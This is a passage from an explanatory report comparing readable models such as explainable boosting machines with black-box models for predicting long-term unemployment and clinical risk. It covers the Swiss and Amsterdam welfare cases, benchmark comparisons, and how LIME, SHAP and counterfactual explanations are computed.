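| Past unemployment | 14 months | +0.5 |
| Vocational qualification | none | +0.3 |
| Age | 51 | +0.2 |
| Past unemployment and qualification together | 14 months, none | +0.3 |
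| Sum | | −0.3 |

A sum of −0.3 converts to a probability of 43%. The table shows the whole calculation, so it is a faithful explanation. A caseworker can also use the model to see how the score would differ if Ana had a qualification. If the lookup tables gave −0.2 for having a qualification and −0.2 for the pair, her sum would be −1.3 and her probability 21%.

As in logistic regression, the contributions add up as log-odds, not percentages. Ana's age added 5 percentage points to her probability, which would otherwise be 38%, but being 51 can add a different number of points for someone whose other contributions differ.

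### Reading the curves

Räz fitted EBMs to Swiss jobseekers' records and found them nearly as accurate as the best black-box model. In one fitted curve, the risk of long-term unemployment rises with a person's insured income up to about 4,000 francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. A model with a single weight for income could not capture this pattern.

The original curve also had sudden spikes and drops. Five numerical features had curves like this, and an expert judged the fluctuations to be artefacts. They make a curve hard to read and can also be unfair. A jobseeker whose income falls on a spike gets a higher score than people earning slightly more or less, and no caseworker could justify the difference. Räz smoothed the curves, which lowered the AUC modestly overall but more noticeably in one of the four test years.

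The full Swiss model had 57 features. A person can read each curve separately but can't keep all 57 in mind, along with the surfaces for pairs of features. Räz therefore removed the least important features and refitted the model. Removing up to a third of them lowered the AUC only slightly. The 30-feature version still had 15 pair terms in addition to its 30 curves, so an agency that wants its staff to understand the model as a whole would need to remove more. A version with five features still had an AUC of almost 0.74, and an agency could publish its five curves on one page.

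Overlapping features cause a different problem. Suppose the job centre adds a feature for months on benefits, which nearly always equals months unemployed, and the two should together contribute 0.5 to Ana's sum. The model could assign all of it to one feature or 0.25 to each, and her probability would be the same. Liyanage and Thayasivam write that fitting one feature at a time reduces such problems. It does make the model less likely to assign everything to one feature, but an even split is just as arbitrary and makes each feature look half as important. If the caseworker sees only the three largest contributions, Ana's history of unemployment might not be among them. It is safer to add up the contributions of closely related features and show the total.

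Experiments in the same paper suggest how far contributions can shift while accuracy barely changes. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs on a standard US data set to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With default settings, the AUC was 0.929 and sex was the fourth most important feature, with an average contribution of 0.44. They then searched for settings that also narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. With those settings, the AUC was 0.928 and sex fell to tenth place, with an average contribution of 0.14.

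An auditor cannot conclude from the ranking alone that the second model treats men and women much more equally, because other features, such as marital status, can carry some of the same information. The auditor would have to compare the predictions for the two groups directly.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, American researchers built models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a separate model made of readable rules included one that said asthma lowers a patient's risk. The researchers decided that the neural network was too dangerous to use because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

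Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a forerunner of the EBM, fitted to the records of about 14,000 patients. The model again associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so aggressively, often in intensive care, that fewer of them died. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, they would have lost the treatment that reduced their risk.

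The pattern was discovered in readable models, which had learned it too, although Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, retell the case as the story of a black box that had learned something wrong. The case shows that doctors can find such patterns in a readable model and correct them before anyone relies on the scores, not that readable models avoid them. Accuracy tests would not have exposed the danger, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care.

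The doctors were also lucky that asthma had its own term in the model and that any lung specialist would have found a protective effect suspicious. A similar distortion spread over a dozen less familiar features could easily go unnoticed. Once someone finds a distorted term, an additive model is simple to repair. Analysts can set the contribution for asthma to zero or replace it with a value that doctors consider sensible. Removing asthma from the data before fitting the model would be riskier, because related features could absorb the same effect.

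Padmanabhan and colleagues stress that explanations of predictive models describe associations, not causes. The asthma term is an extreme example. If Ana's lack of a qualification adds 0.3 to her sum, a training course would not necessarily take 0.3 off it, because people who have qualifications may differ from her in many other ways. To find out whether courses help, the job centre would need a comparison like the one Harmon and colleagues made at the Danish age cut-offs.

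### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an EBM called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers normally make that choice, and investigators can then demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model used 15 features and flagged every application with a score above 0.56. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

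The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on earlier applications, which investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

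By a different measure from the city's, the original model was harder on the Dutch, because 40% of the Dutch people it flagged turned out not to need investigation, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch. A model generally cannot satisfy both measures if the true rate of problems differs between the two groups. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

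The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Problematic applications counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one, and the reverse held for applications without problems. This removed most of the gap on the earlier applications. In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications.

In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went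 back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their choices were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications needed investigation, and the cases were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. In an additive model, analysts can correct for this by lowering b alone, here by about 2.6. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

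Some of that reversal may have been chance. If the pilot produced 200 wrong flags, and men and women applied in equal numbers, a gap of 22% would mean about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would arise nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The project team wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have shown how much of the reversal was chance, but would have put more applicants through needless investigations.

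As with the British model for benefit advances, the bias was visible only in a comparison of results across groups, not in the EBM's curves. Openness still helped, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Among other things, these tests showed that making the model fairer by nationality had made it less fair to full-time parents. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, is less informative. Last changed in September 2025, it lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, claims the pilot did not support.

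Räz tried a different remedy on the Swiss data, setting a separate threshold for each of three age groups. This leaves the curves unchanged, so the model stays just as readable. It made the rates of wrong flags much more equal, but the share of future long-term unemployed people whom the model identified fell from 80% to 66%.

### Readable rules from tabular foundation models

Recent work tries to combine readable rules with a new type of black box, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables of data. It can predict the outcome of a new case from labelled past cases without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses such a model to write a separate linear rule for each person.

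Their method, TICL³, first fits a linear model to the foundation model's predictions for all the past cases. For a new person such as Ana, it then finds the 400 past cases most similar to hers in the foundation model's representation, and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those cases. Ana's score is the sum of the two models' outputs. Because the second model differs from person to person, the method can capture non-linear effects and interactions, although Ana's score is still a simple weighted sum.

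On four collections of test data sets, TICL³ classified between 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points more cases correctly than an EBM, and came within 1.6 points of the foundation model. The researchers used at most 1,600 training cases per data set. An employment service may have hundreds of thousands, so the advantage might not hold there.

TICL³ is also harder to understand than the final sum it produces. Ana's caseworker could check the arithmetic, but not why the foundation model chose those 400 people or how Ana's features influenced the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the result by influencing the selection or the weights. They also warn that a small change in a person's data can lead the model to choose different past cases and substantially change the explanation. In a faster variant, every feature had a weight of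 zero for 44% of the real cases tested, so the readable rule could not explain why those people's scores differed.

An EBM applies the same curves to everyone, so an agency can publish them in advance and an auditor can check them once. TICL³ produces a new rule for every applicant, and part of the reason for each rule remains hidden in a black-box model. A hospital or agency that has to justify its decisions would need the extra accuracy to outweigh this loss of transparency.

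## Measuring how much accuracy a black box adds

An agency can weigh extra accuracy against a loss of transparency only if it knows how much accuracy it would gain. Published figures from other agencies are little help. The AUCs that Kern and colleagues cite for employment services in several countries range from 0.63 to 0.83, but the models predict different outcomes for different populations. The agency has to run the competing models on its own records and compare them for the decision it faces.

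### A fair comparison

The comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the decision: the outcome, the moment of prediction, and the number of places or the threshold.
2. Fit at least four models to the same past cases: a trivial rule such as "long past unemployment first", a linear model, an EBM and a strong black box such as boosted trees.
3. Give every model the same information and the same effort in choosing its settings.
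4. Test all of them on cases from a later period.
5. Compare AUC, calibration and the errors at the real threshold, for everyone and for each group, with margins of error.

It is easy to put much more work into the black box than into the linear model, which can exaggerate how much accuracy the black box adds. In the German trial, Kern and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 157 features, many of which overlapped, and it had an AUC of 0.700. A penalised version, which shrinks the weights so that chance patterns count for less, reached 0.760, and boosted trees reached 0.770. The boosted trees therefore added 0.010 over the penalised regression, though comparing them only with the ordinary regression would have suggested a gain of 0.070.

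Whether the test cases must come from a later period than the training cases depends on how the agency will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study that tests models on many tables of data, gives the example of two analysts with the same financial transactions. One wants to find past frauds that nobody noticed, so a random sample of past transactions is a fair test. The other wants to stop frauds as they happen and has to test on later transactions, because a random sample would overstate the accuracy of any model that relies on patterns specific to one period. An employment service that scores new registrants needs later test cases for the same reason. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere should also ask for a test on hospitals that contributed no training cases.

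AUC alone is not enough because it counts every pair of people, including pairs far from the threshold. Two models with the same AUC can therefore differ in how well they select people for 200 places. Calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, hardly matters if the agency takes the 200 highest scores, but it matters a great deal if the threshold is a fixed probability, as in Amsterdam's Smart Check, or if caseworkers read the probabilities.

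### The job centre's 200 places

Suppose that analysts at the invented job centre, with its 1,000 registrants, test a black box against the small decision tree and simpler ways of filling the 200 places:

| How the centre picks 200 people | How many of them become long-term unemployed |
|---|---|
| Lottery among all registrants | 40 |
| Lottery among people with more than 12 months of past unemployment | 70 |
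| Small decision tree | 90 |
| Black box | 96 |
| Perfect foresight | 200 |

Selecting people by a single fact about each of them achieves more than half of the black box's improvement over a lottery. Replacing the tree with the black box raises the hit rate from 45% to 48%, a gain of 6 people per 1,000 registrants.

One month of data is not enough to tell whether the 3-point gain of one model over the other is real. The standard error, a measure of how much a hit rate typically varies by chance, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

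The analysts can measure the difference somewhat more precisely by looking only at the people on whom the models disagree. Suppose 140 people are on both lists. They add the same number of hits to each, so the whole difference comes from the other 60 people on each list, perhaps 20 hits on one and 26 on the other. The standard error of that difference is about 5 people, so a gap of 6 could still plausibly be due to chance. If the black box does find 6 more people a month, the centre needs about six months of registrants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It must then wait another year for the outcomes, unless it uses older records.

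### Swiss and German jobseekers

The most direct evidence on readable models in employment services comes from Räz, who used Swiss records from 2014 to 2019. Each year has between 164,000 and 181,000 jobseekers, about a fifth of whom became long-term unemployed. Räz trained every model on one year and tested it on the next, and did not touch the 2019 data until all other work was complete. These are the AUCs (XGBoost is a fast form of boosted trees):

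| Test year | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | Gradient boosting | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.7523 | 0.7681 | 0.7565 | 0.7684 | 0.7750 |
| 2016 | 0.7496 | 0.7674 | 0.7560 | 0.7721 | 0.7739 |
| 2017 | 0.7482 | 0.7630 | 0.7518 | 0.7686 | 0.7706 |
| 2018 | 0.7443 | 0.7607 | 0.7490 | 0.7670 | 0.7697 |
| 2019 | 0.7589 | 0.7593 | 0.7435 | 0.7504 | 0.7619 |

In the first four years, XGBoost's AUC was less than 0.01 higher than the EBM's and 0.022 to 0.025 higher than logistic regression's. In 2019 its lead over both shrank to about 0.003, and the other two black boxes did worse than logistic regression. Räz could not explain the change. Sampling error is an unlikely cause because it is only about 0.002 for each AUC, given the roughly 30,000 long-term unemployed people in the test year. An agency that had chosen XGBoost based on the 2018 results would have lost most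 of the expected advantage over logistic regression within a year.

The EBM might have come even closer with more interactions, which Räz found raised its accuracy, but Räz capped them at 30 to keep the model readable. For XGBoost, 50 trials of other settings brought no real improvement. Räz concludes that Rudin is not quite right to call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, because a small gap remains.

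One weakness of the data is that nobody knows when officials entered some of the features. If they filled in a field after a person had been unemployed for months, the field could reveal the outcome. Räz expects this to affect all the models alike, though a flexible model might gain more accuracy from such a leak than a linear one.

Räz compared the models by AUC only. Kern and colleagues, whose German trial had no EBM, also reported hit rates. They trained their models on data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells of unemployment that began in 2016. Of the 10% of spells that each model scored highest, 35.1% became long-term for the penalised logistic regression and 37.4% for boosted trees. Boosted trees therefore identified 2.3 more long-term spells per 1,000 tested, and with nearly 9,000 spells on each list, that gain is too large to put down to chance. When the researchers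 selected the top 25% instead, the hit rates were 29.0% and 29.6%, and the gain fell to about 1.5 per 1,000.

Changing the model also changed who would get support. The penalised regression placed non-Germans in the top 25% less often than Germans, by 9 percentage points, and boosted trees did so by 12 points, although non-Germans' actual rate of long-term unemployment was only 2 points lower. Neither model used nationality. Training the boosted trees on 2015 alone cut the gap to 8 points, so the choice of training years affected the gap as much as the choice of model did.

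### Hospital patients

A 2019 systematic review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues covered 71 clinical prediction studies, with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning had the higher average AUC in the other 137, where flaws in the studies may have favoured it.

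*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in predicting falls in hospital. The study started from a score that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals complete every shift, with 18 items whose points were set by experts. The researchers recalculated the points from about 34,000 admissions but kept the score a simple sum. They also required, for example, that a higher age band never earn fewer points than a lower one.

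The existing score had an AUC of 0.86. A better readable score reached 0.90, or 0.91 with 22 more items from the patient record, and XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same items. A hospital that compared XGBoost only with its existing score would attribute the full gain of 0.08 to the black box, even though a readable score could achieve 0.05 of it.

Even the remaining 0.03 is hard to interpret, because the models predicted preventive care rather than falls. Fewer than 1% of the admissions included a fall, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues based their labels on preventive measures such as bed alarms and constant observation. They labelled patients high-risk if staff used many of these measures for at least half of the stay, and low-risk if staff used almost none. XGBoost may just be better at predicting nurses' decisions, which depend partly on the existing score.

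The labels carry some information about falls, since about 1.6% of the high-risk group fell, compared with 0.5% of the low-risk group. But 108 patients in the low-risk group fell, compared with 221 in the high-risk group. The study also left out most patients between the two extremes, which makes any model look better, and it split the admissions at random instead of by date.

Results vary widely from one medical data set to another. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for logistic regression and CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, on nine clinical classification tasks. Logistic regression had the higher AUC on four of them, by up to 0.032. CatBoost had the higher AUC on the other five, by less than 0.005 on two and by 0.046 to 0.062 on the COVID-19, diabetes and kidney data. A hospital might well consider the larger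 gains worth having, but it could not tell from the average of the nine results whether to expect them on its own data.

### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer the strongest black box for tables of data. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win on ten data sets for every one it loses. In June 2025, the foundation model TabPFNv2 scored 1,414, slightly below a carefully tuned XGBoost at 1,446.

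The order had changed by October 2026. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that month's ranking, in which the newer TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859 points, XGBoost 1,359, the EBM 1,254 and the linear model 988.

Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much, so the ranking also gives each method's average gap to the best result on each data set. In 13 of the 51 data sets, the outcome is a quantity, such as a price. In the other 38 it is a category, and the average gap is about 9% for TabPFN-3.5, 20% for XGBoost, 22% for the EBM and 32% for the linear model. On these tasks, which resemble decisions about people, the EBM is almost level with XGBoost, but TabPFN-3.5 is well ahead of both. The data sets come from many fields, though, and some of their outcomes are probably much easier to predict than whether someone will find a job.

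*Beyond IID* tested three foundation models in June 2026. They did well on up to 100,000 training cases, but older methods did better on larger data sets and on tests with entirely new groups, such as new hospitals. By October, newer foundation models led the overall ranking on the same 142 data sets, according to Cheng and colleagues. The Swiss employment service registers well over 100,000 people a year, so it would have to run its own test.

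That test is now quick to run. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model's technical report, gives a fitting time of about 2 seconds per 1,000 cases, compared with 1,107 seconds for a tuned CatBoost. An agency can therefore use a foundation model to estimate how much accuracy is available, even if it would never base a decision on one. The agency has little reason to consider a black box if the EBM comes close to that estimate. If the EBM falls well short, analysts can look for a missing interaction and add it.

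A model can rank people by risk more accurately without estimating their probabilities more accurately. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients so that their true risks were known, which is never the case with real data. The study compared three foundation models with a logistic regression adapted for rare outcomes, in 48 main scenarios with 200 to 3,000 patients. Some scenarios included non-linear effects and interactions.

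TabPFN-3.5's probabilities were about as close to the truth as the regression's in 44 of the 48 scenarios. They were closer in the other 4, and all 4 had 200 patients and an outcome that affected only 3%. The margin for "about as close" was so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model would have counted as no better than the regression.

Another foundation model, TabICLv2, did worse. Its predicted risk averaged about 2.4% when 3% of patients had the outcome and it had 3,000 patients to learn from. Ebrahim also found that a classical additive model had the least accurate probabilities with only 200 patients, which is a reason for caution when fitting readable curves to a small sample. On real clinical data, no model's probabilities stayed accurate when the outcome became more or less common, but adjusting them with data from 500 local patients largely solved the problem.

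### Why the gap is often small

Records about people leave out much of what decides their future. Whether Ana finds work may depend on a former colleague hearing of a vacancy, which nothing in her file predicts. Suppose the job centre's tree is exactly right, so that each person's true risk is the 10%, 25% or 50% it gives their group. Its AUC is then only 0.72, and no model with the same information can do better.

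More data may not help much either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15. They had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected since the child's birth. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and job loss. They predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables an expert had chosen. Today's methods might do better, but they would have to work with the same records.

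Noise of this kind also makes it hard to tell models apart. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set of near-equal models can be written as

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the model with the smallest error, and ε is the extra error the agency is willing to accept. Rudin and her colleagues argue that noisy outcomes tend to make this set large relative to the range of models under consideration, and that a large set is more likely to contain a simple model. Agencies therefore have good reason to look for a readable model of nearly equal accuracy, though one may not exist.

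Models with nearly equal accuracy can still choose different people. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) compared the lists that the German models produced. Random forests and boosted trees agreed most closely, yet when each picked the top 10%, about a fifth of the people on each list were missing from the other. Both models relied most on age, while the logistic regressions relied more on past unemployment.

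Ana could therefore get a place under one model but not under another that is just as accurate. This weakens the case for a black box that is only slightly more accurate, because most of the people it adds to the list replace others who had a similar claim to a place. An agency should also record why it chose its model, since accuracy alone may not justify the choice.

A black box usually adds more accuracy on images, text and signals than on records like a jobseeker's. Someone has already condensed the jobseeker's history into features such as months unemployed, each of which helps predict risk by itself. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray is almost useless alone, because a tumour shows up only in the pattern of thousands of pixels and can appear anywhere in the image. A neural network can capture that pattern, but an EBM with one curve per pixel and a few pairs of pixels could not.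 The same is true of the order of words in a doctor's notes or the shape of a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. An agency that adds such material to its records should expect a larger gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model and measure it again.

### Predicting risk and choosing whom to help

The people at highest risk are not always the people a support programme helps most. Suppose the job centre's programme lowers the risk of long-term unemployment from 50% to 45% in the tree's top group and from 25% to 10% in the middle group. If the centre fills its 200 places by risk, it supports 160 people from the top group and 40 from the middle group, and prevents 8 + 6 = 14 cases of long-term unemployment. If it gives all 200 places to the middle group, it prevents 30 cases.

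Helping the people on the second list would prevent more than twice as many cases of long-term unemployment as helping those on the first. The second list still scores worse on the usual test, because only 50 of its 200 people would have become long-term unemployed without help, compared with 90 on the first. Replacing the tree with the black box would find 6 more people at risk and, at the same average rate of success, prevent about one more case.

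The effects could equally be the opposite. Risk scores predict what will happen under existing practice, so they cannot show what would change with support. To estimate the effect of support, the agency has to compare similar people who did and did not receive the programme, ideally after assigning places at random.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, used Swiss records from 2003 to estimate how each of six programmes would affect each of about 32,000 jobseekers. Vocational, computer and language courses lowered the average risk of long-term unemployment by 5 to 11 percentage points, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.

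They then simulated two orders of priority, one with the people at highest risk first, as in Flanders, and one with those at middling risk first, as in the Austrian plan. When each person received the available programme with the best estimated effect for them, both orders led to an overall long-term unemployment rate of 38.6%.

The choice of programme mattered more. Compared with random assignment, giving people the programme that seemed best for them cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points. With five times as many places, the cut was 3.7 points. These estimates are probably too high, because Zezulka and Genin did not allow for errors in the estimated effects, and choosing the programme with the largest estimated effect for each person tends to favour overestimates. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworkers' original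 choices and the jobseekers' chances.

Real caseworkers may not follow such advice either. Räz cites a randomised trial of a Swiss tool for choosing programmes in 21 employment offices. Few caseworkers accepted the tool, and it had no statistically significant effect on later employment. In another trial, in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers disliked a tool that predicted the length of unemployment rather poorly, but jobseekers returned to work faster.

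## How post-hoc explanations are computed

An agency that chooses a black box has to tell caseworkers and claimants something about each score. Post-hoc methods run the model on altered versions of a person's data and compare the outputs. Most of them work on any model that someone can run, even if its formula is secret. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations give different information about the same score.

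Suppose the job centre buys a black box that uses only two features: whether a person has a long history of unemployment, and whether the job market is weak where they live. The centre runs it on all four combinations and gets these predicted risks of long-term unemployment:

| | Strong local job market | Weak local job market |
|---|---|---|
| Little past unemployment | 10% | 20% |
| Long past unemployment | 30% | 60% |

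Ana has both features, so she scores 60%. Starting from 10%, long unemployment alone adds 20 points and a weak job market alone adds 10, but the two together add 50, and the extra 20 points are the interaction. Because this model has only two features, the table explains it completely. A model with 50 yes-or-no features has more than a quadrillion combinations, so any explanation has to leave most of them out.

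### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which Sweden's employment service has since used in its job-support tool. It looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is an altered version of the person's data, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets less like the original data. Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g, in practice usually a limit on the number of features shown.

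Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does by default with numerical records:

1. It splits each feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the past cases.
2. It invents 5,000 people by picking a bin at random for every feature, and then a value within the bin.
3. It runs the black box on each invented person.
4. It gives each of them the weight e^(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features on which they fall into a different bin from the real person, and ν is the width of the neighbourhood.
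5. It fits a weighted linear regression to the scores and displays the largest coefficients.

For Ana there are only four possible people to invent. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only Ana and her two nearest neighbours count, the arithmetic is short. Without the long unemployment her score would be 20%, so unemployment gets 60 − 20 = 40 points. With a strong job market it would be 30%, so the job market gets 60 − 30 = 30. The fitted line is

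score = −10 + 40 (if long unemployment) + 30 (if weak job market)

It is exactly right for Ana and both neighbours. For a person with neither feature it gives an impossible −10%.

A wider neighbourhood changes the coefficients. If all four combinations count equally, they are 30 and 20, and the line puts Ana at 55% instead of 60%. The default width gives about 32 and 22. Caseworkers would probably never see this setting, yet it moves the coefficient for unemployment by up to 10 points. Garreau and von Luxburg found that in other models a coefficient can even switch from positive to negative as the width changes. They recommend wide neighbourhoods, where the results are steadier, but these also include many people who are not much like Ana.

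The choice of bins also affects the explanation. Two people in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the black box scores them differently. When the researchers explained a linear model with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients for one case close to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even near the person. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the invented cases and showing users the result.

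### SHAP

SHAP divides the gap between a person's score and a reference score among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is a set of features that does not include i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the person's own values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP therefore switches the features from reference values to the person's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every order.

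With two features there are two orders. The reference here is a person with neither feature, who scores 10%:

| Order | Long unemployment adds | Weak job market adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Job market first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The contributions of 10, 30 and 20 add up to Ana's score of 60. They match LIME's figures for the widest neighbourhood, but with more features the two methods would usually differ.

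Twenty features produce over a million sets, so the software evaluates only a sample of them or uses shortcuts that work for particular models, such as trees. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. It gives the person and the reference infinite weight, which forces the line through both.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning contributions to features has three properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP's averaging to an improvised rule. The proof does not determine which reference values to use, and that choice can change the contributions as much as LIME's width does.

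### Why the lists hide the interaction

LIME and SHAP both give one number per feature. Adding up the numbers gives a prediction for each of the four combinations, which can be compared with the black box:

| Long unemployment | Weak job market | Black box | SHAP list added up | Narrow LIME list added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% | −10% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 30% | 20% |
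| Yes | Yes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

No sum of two separate effects can match all four scores, so each method gets some of them wrong.

A second black box could score the four combinations at 10%, 40%, 30% and 60%. This model has no interaction, because unemployment always adds 30 points and the job market always adds 20. SHAP gives Ana the same list for both models, 30 and 20, so a caseworker who sees only the list cannot tell whether the features interact. The LIME list has the same weakness, because it would still be 40 and 30 if a person with neither feature scored 0% instead of 10%, although the interaction would then be 10 points instead of 20.

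This matters when someone uses the list to work out what would happen if a fact changed. A caseworker might subtract SHAP's 20 points for the job market from Ana's 60% and conclude that she would score 40% in a stronger area, when the black box would give her 30%. Some SHAP software can compute a separate figure for each pair of features, as an EBM does, but this makes the list much longer. For a few important features, it is simpler to rerun the model with different values and report the new scores.

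### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Suppose the job centre copies the Austrian plan and sends everyone with a risk of 35% or more to an outside organisation. Ana wanted one of the centre's own courses. There are two short counterfactuals for her:

- With little past unemployment, she would have scored 20% and stayed at the centre.
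- With a strong local job market, she would have scored 30% and stayed at the centre.

Either change is enough. Both statements are true of the model, and they do not depend on a reference population or an approximating line.

With more features, a program has to search for the changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

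where x is the person's data, x′ is the altered version and y′ is the score needed. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of past cases from the feature's median. For a yes-or-no feature that fewer than half of people have, the MAD is zero and the formula fails, so analysts have to set a scale by hand.

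The choice of distance measure determines which feature the explanation mentions. The same paper used a neural network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. The program searched for the smallest change that would lower the prediction to the average. Without scaling, it cut the student's grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With each feature scaled by its spread, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and cut the exam score to 34.

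Someone also has to decide which changes count as feasible. Ana cannot undo her past unemployment, so a program limited to changes she can make will mention only the job market, which she could change by moving. Whether she can realistically move depends on her rent and her family, which are not in the file. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactuals show people the situation they need to reach but not how to reach it.

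Changing one feature often does not match a real action, because an action can change several features at once. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a loan applicant who is told to raise his income. If he moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment, which is also a feature, goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a pay rise at his current job, both features improve, so he needs a smaller rise than the explanation stated.

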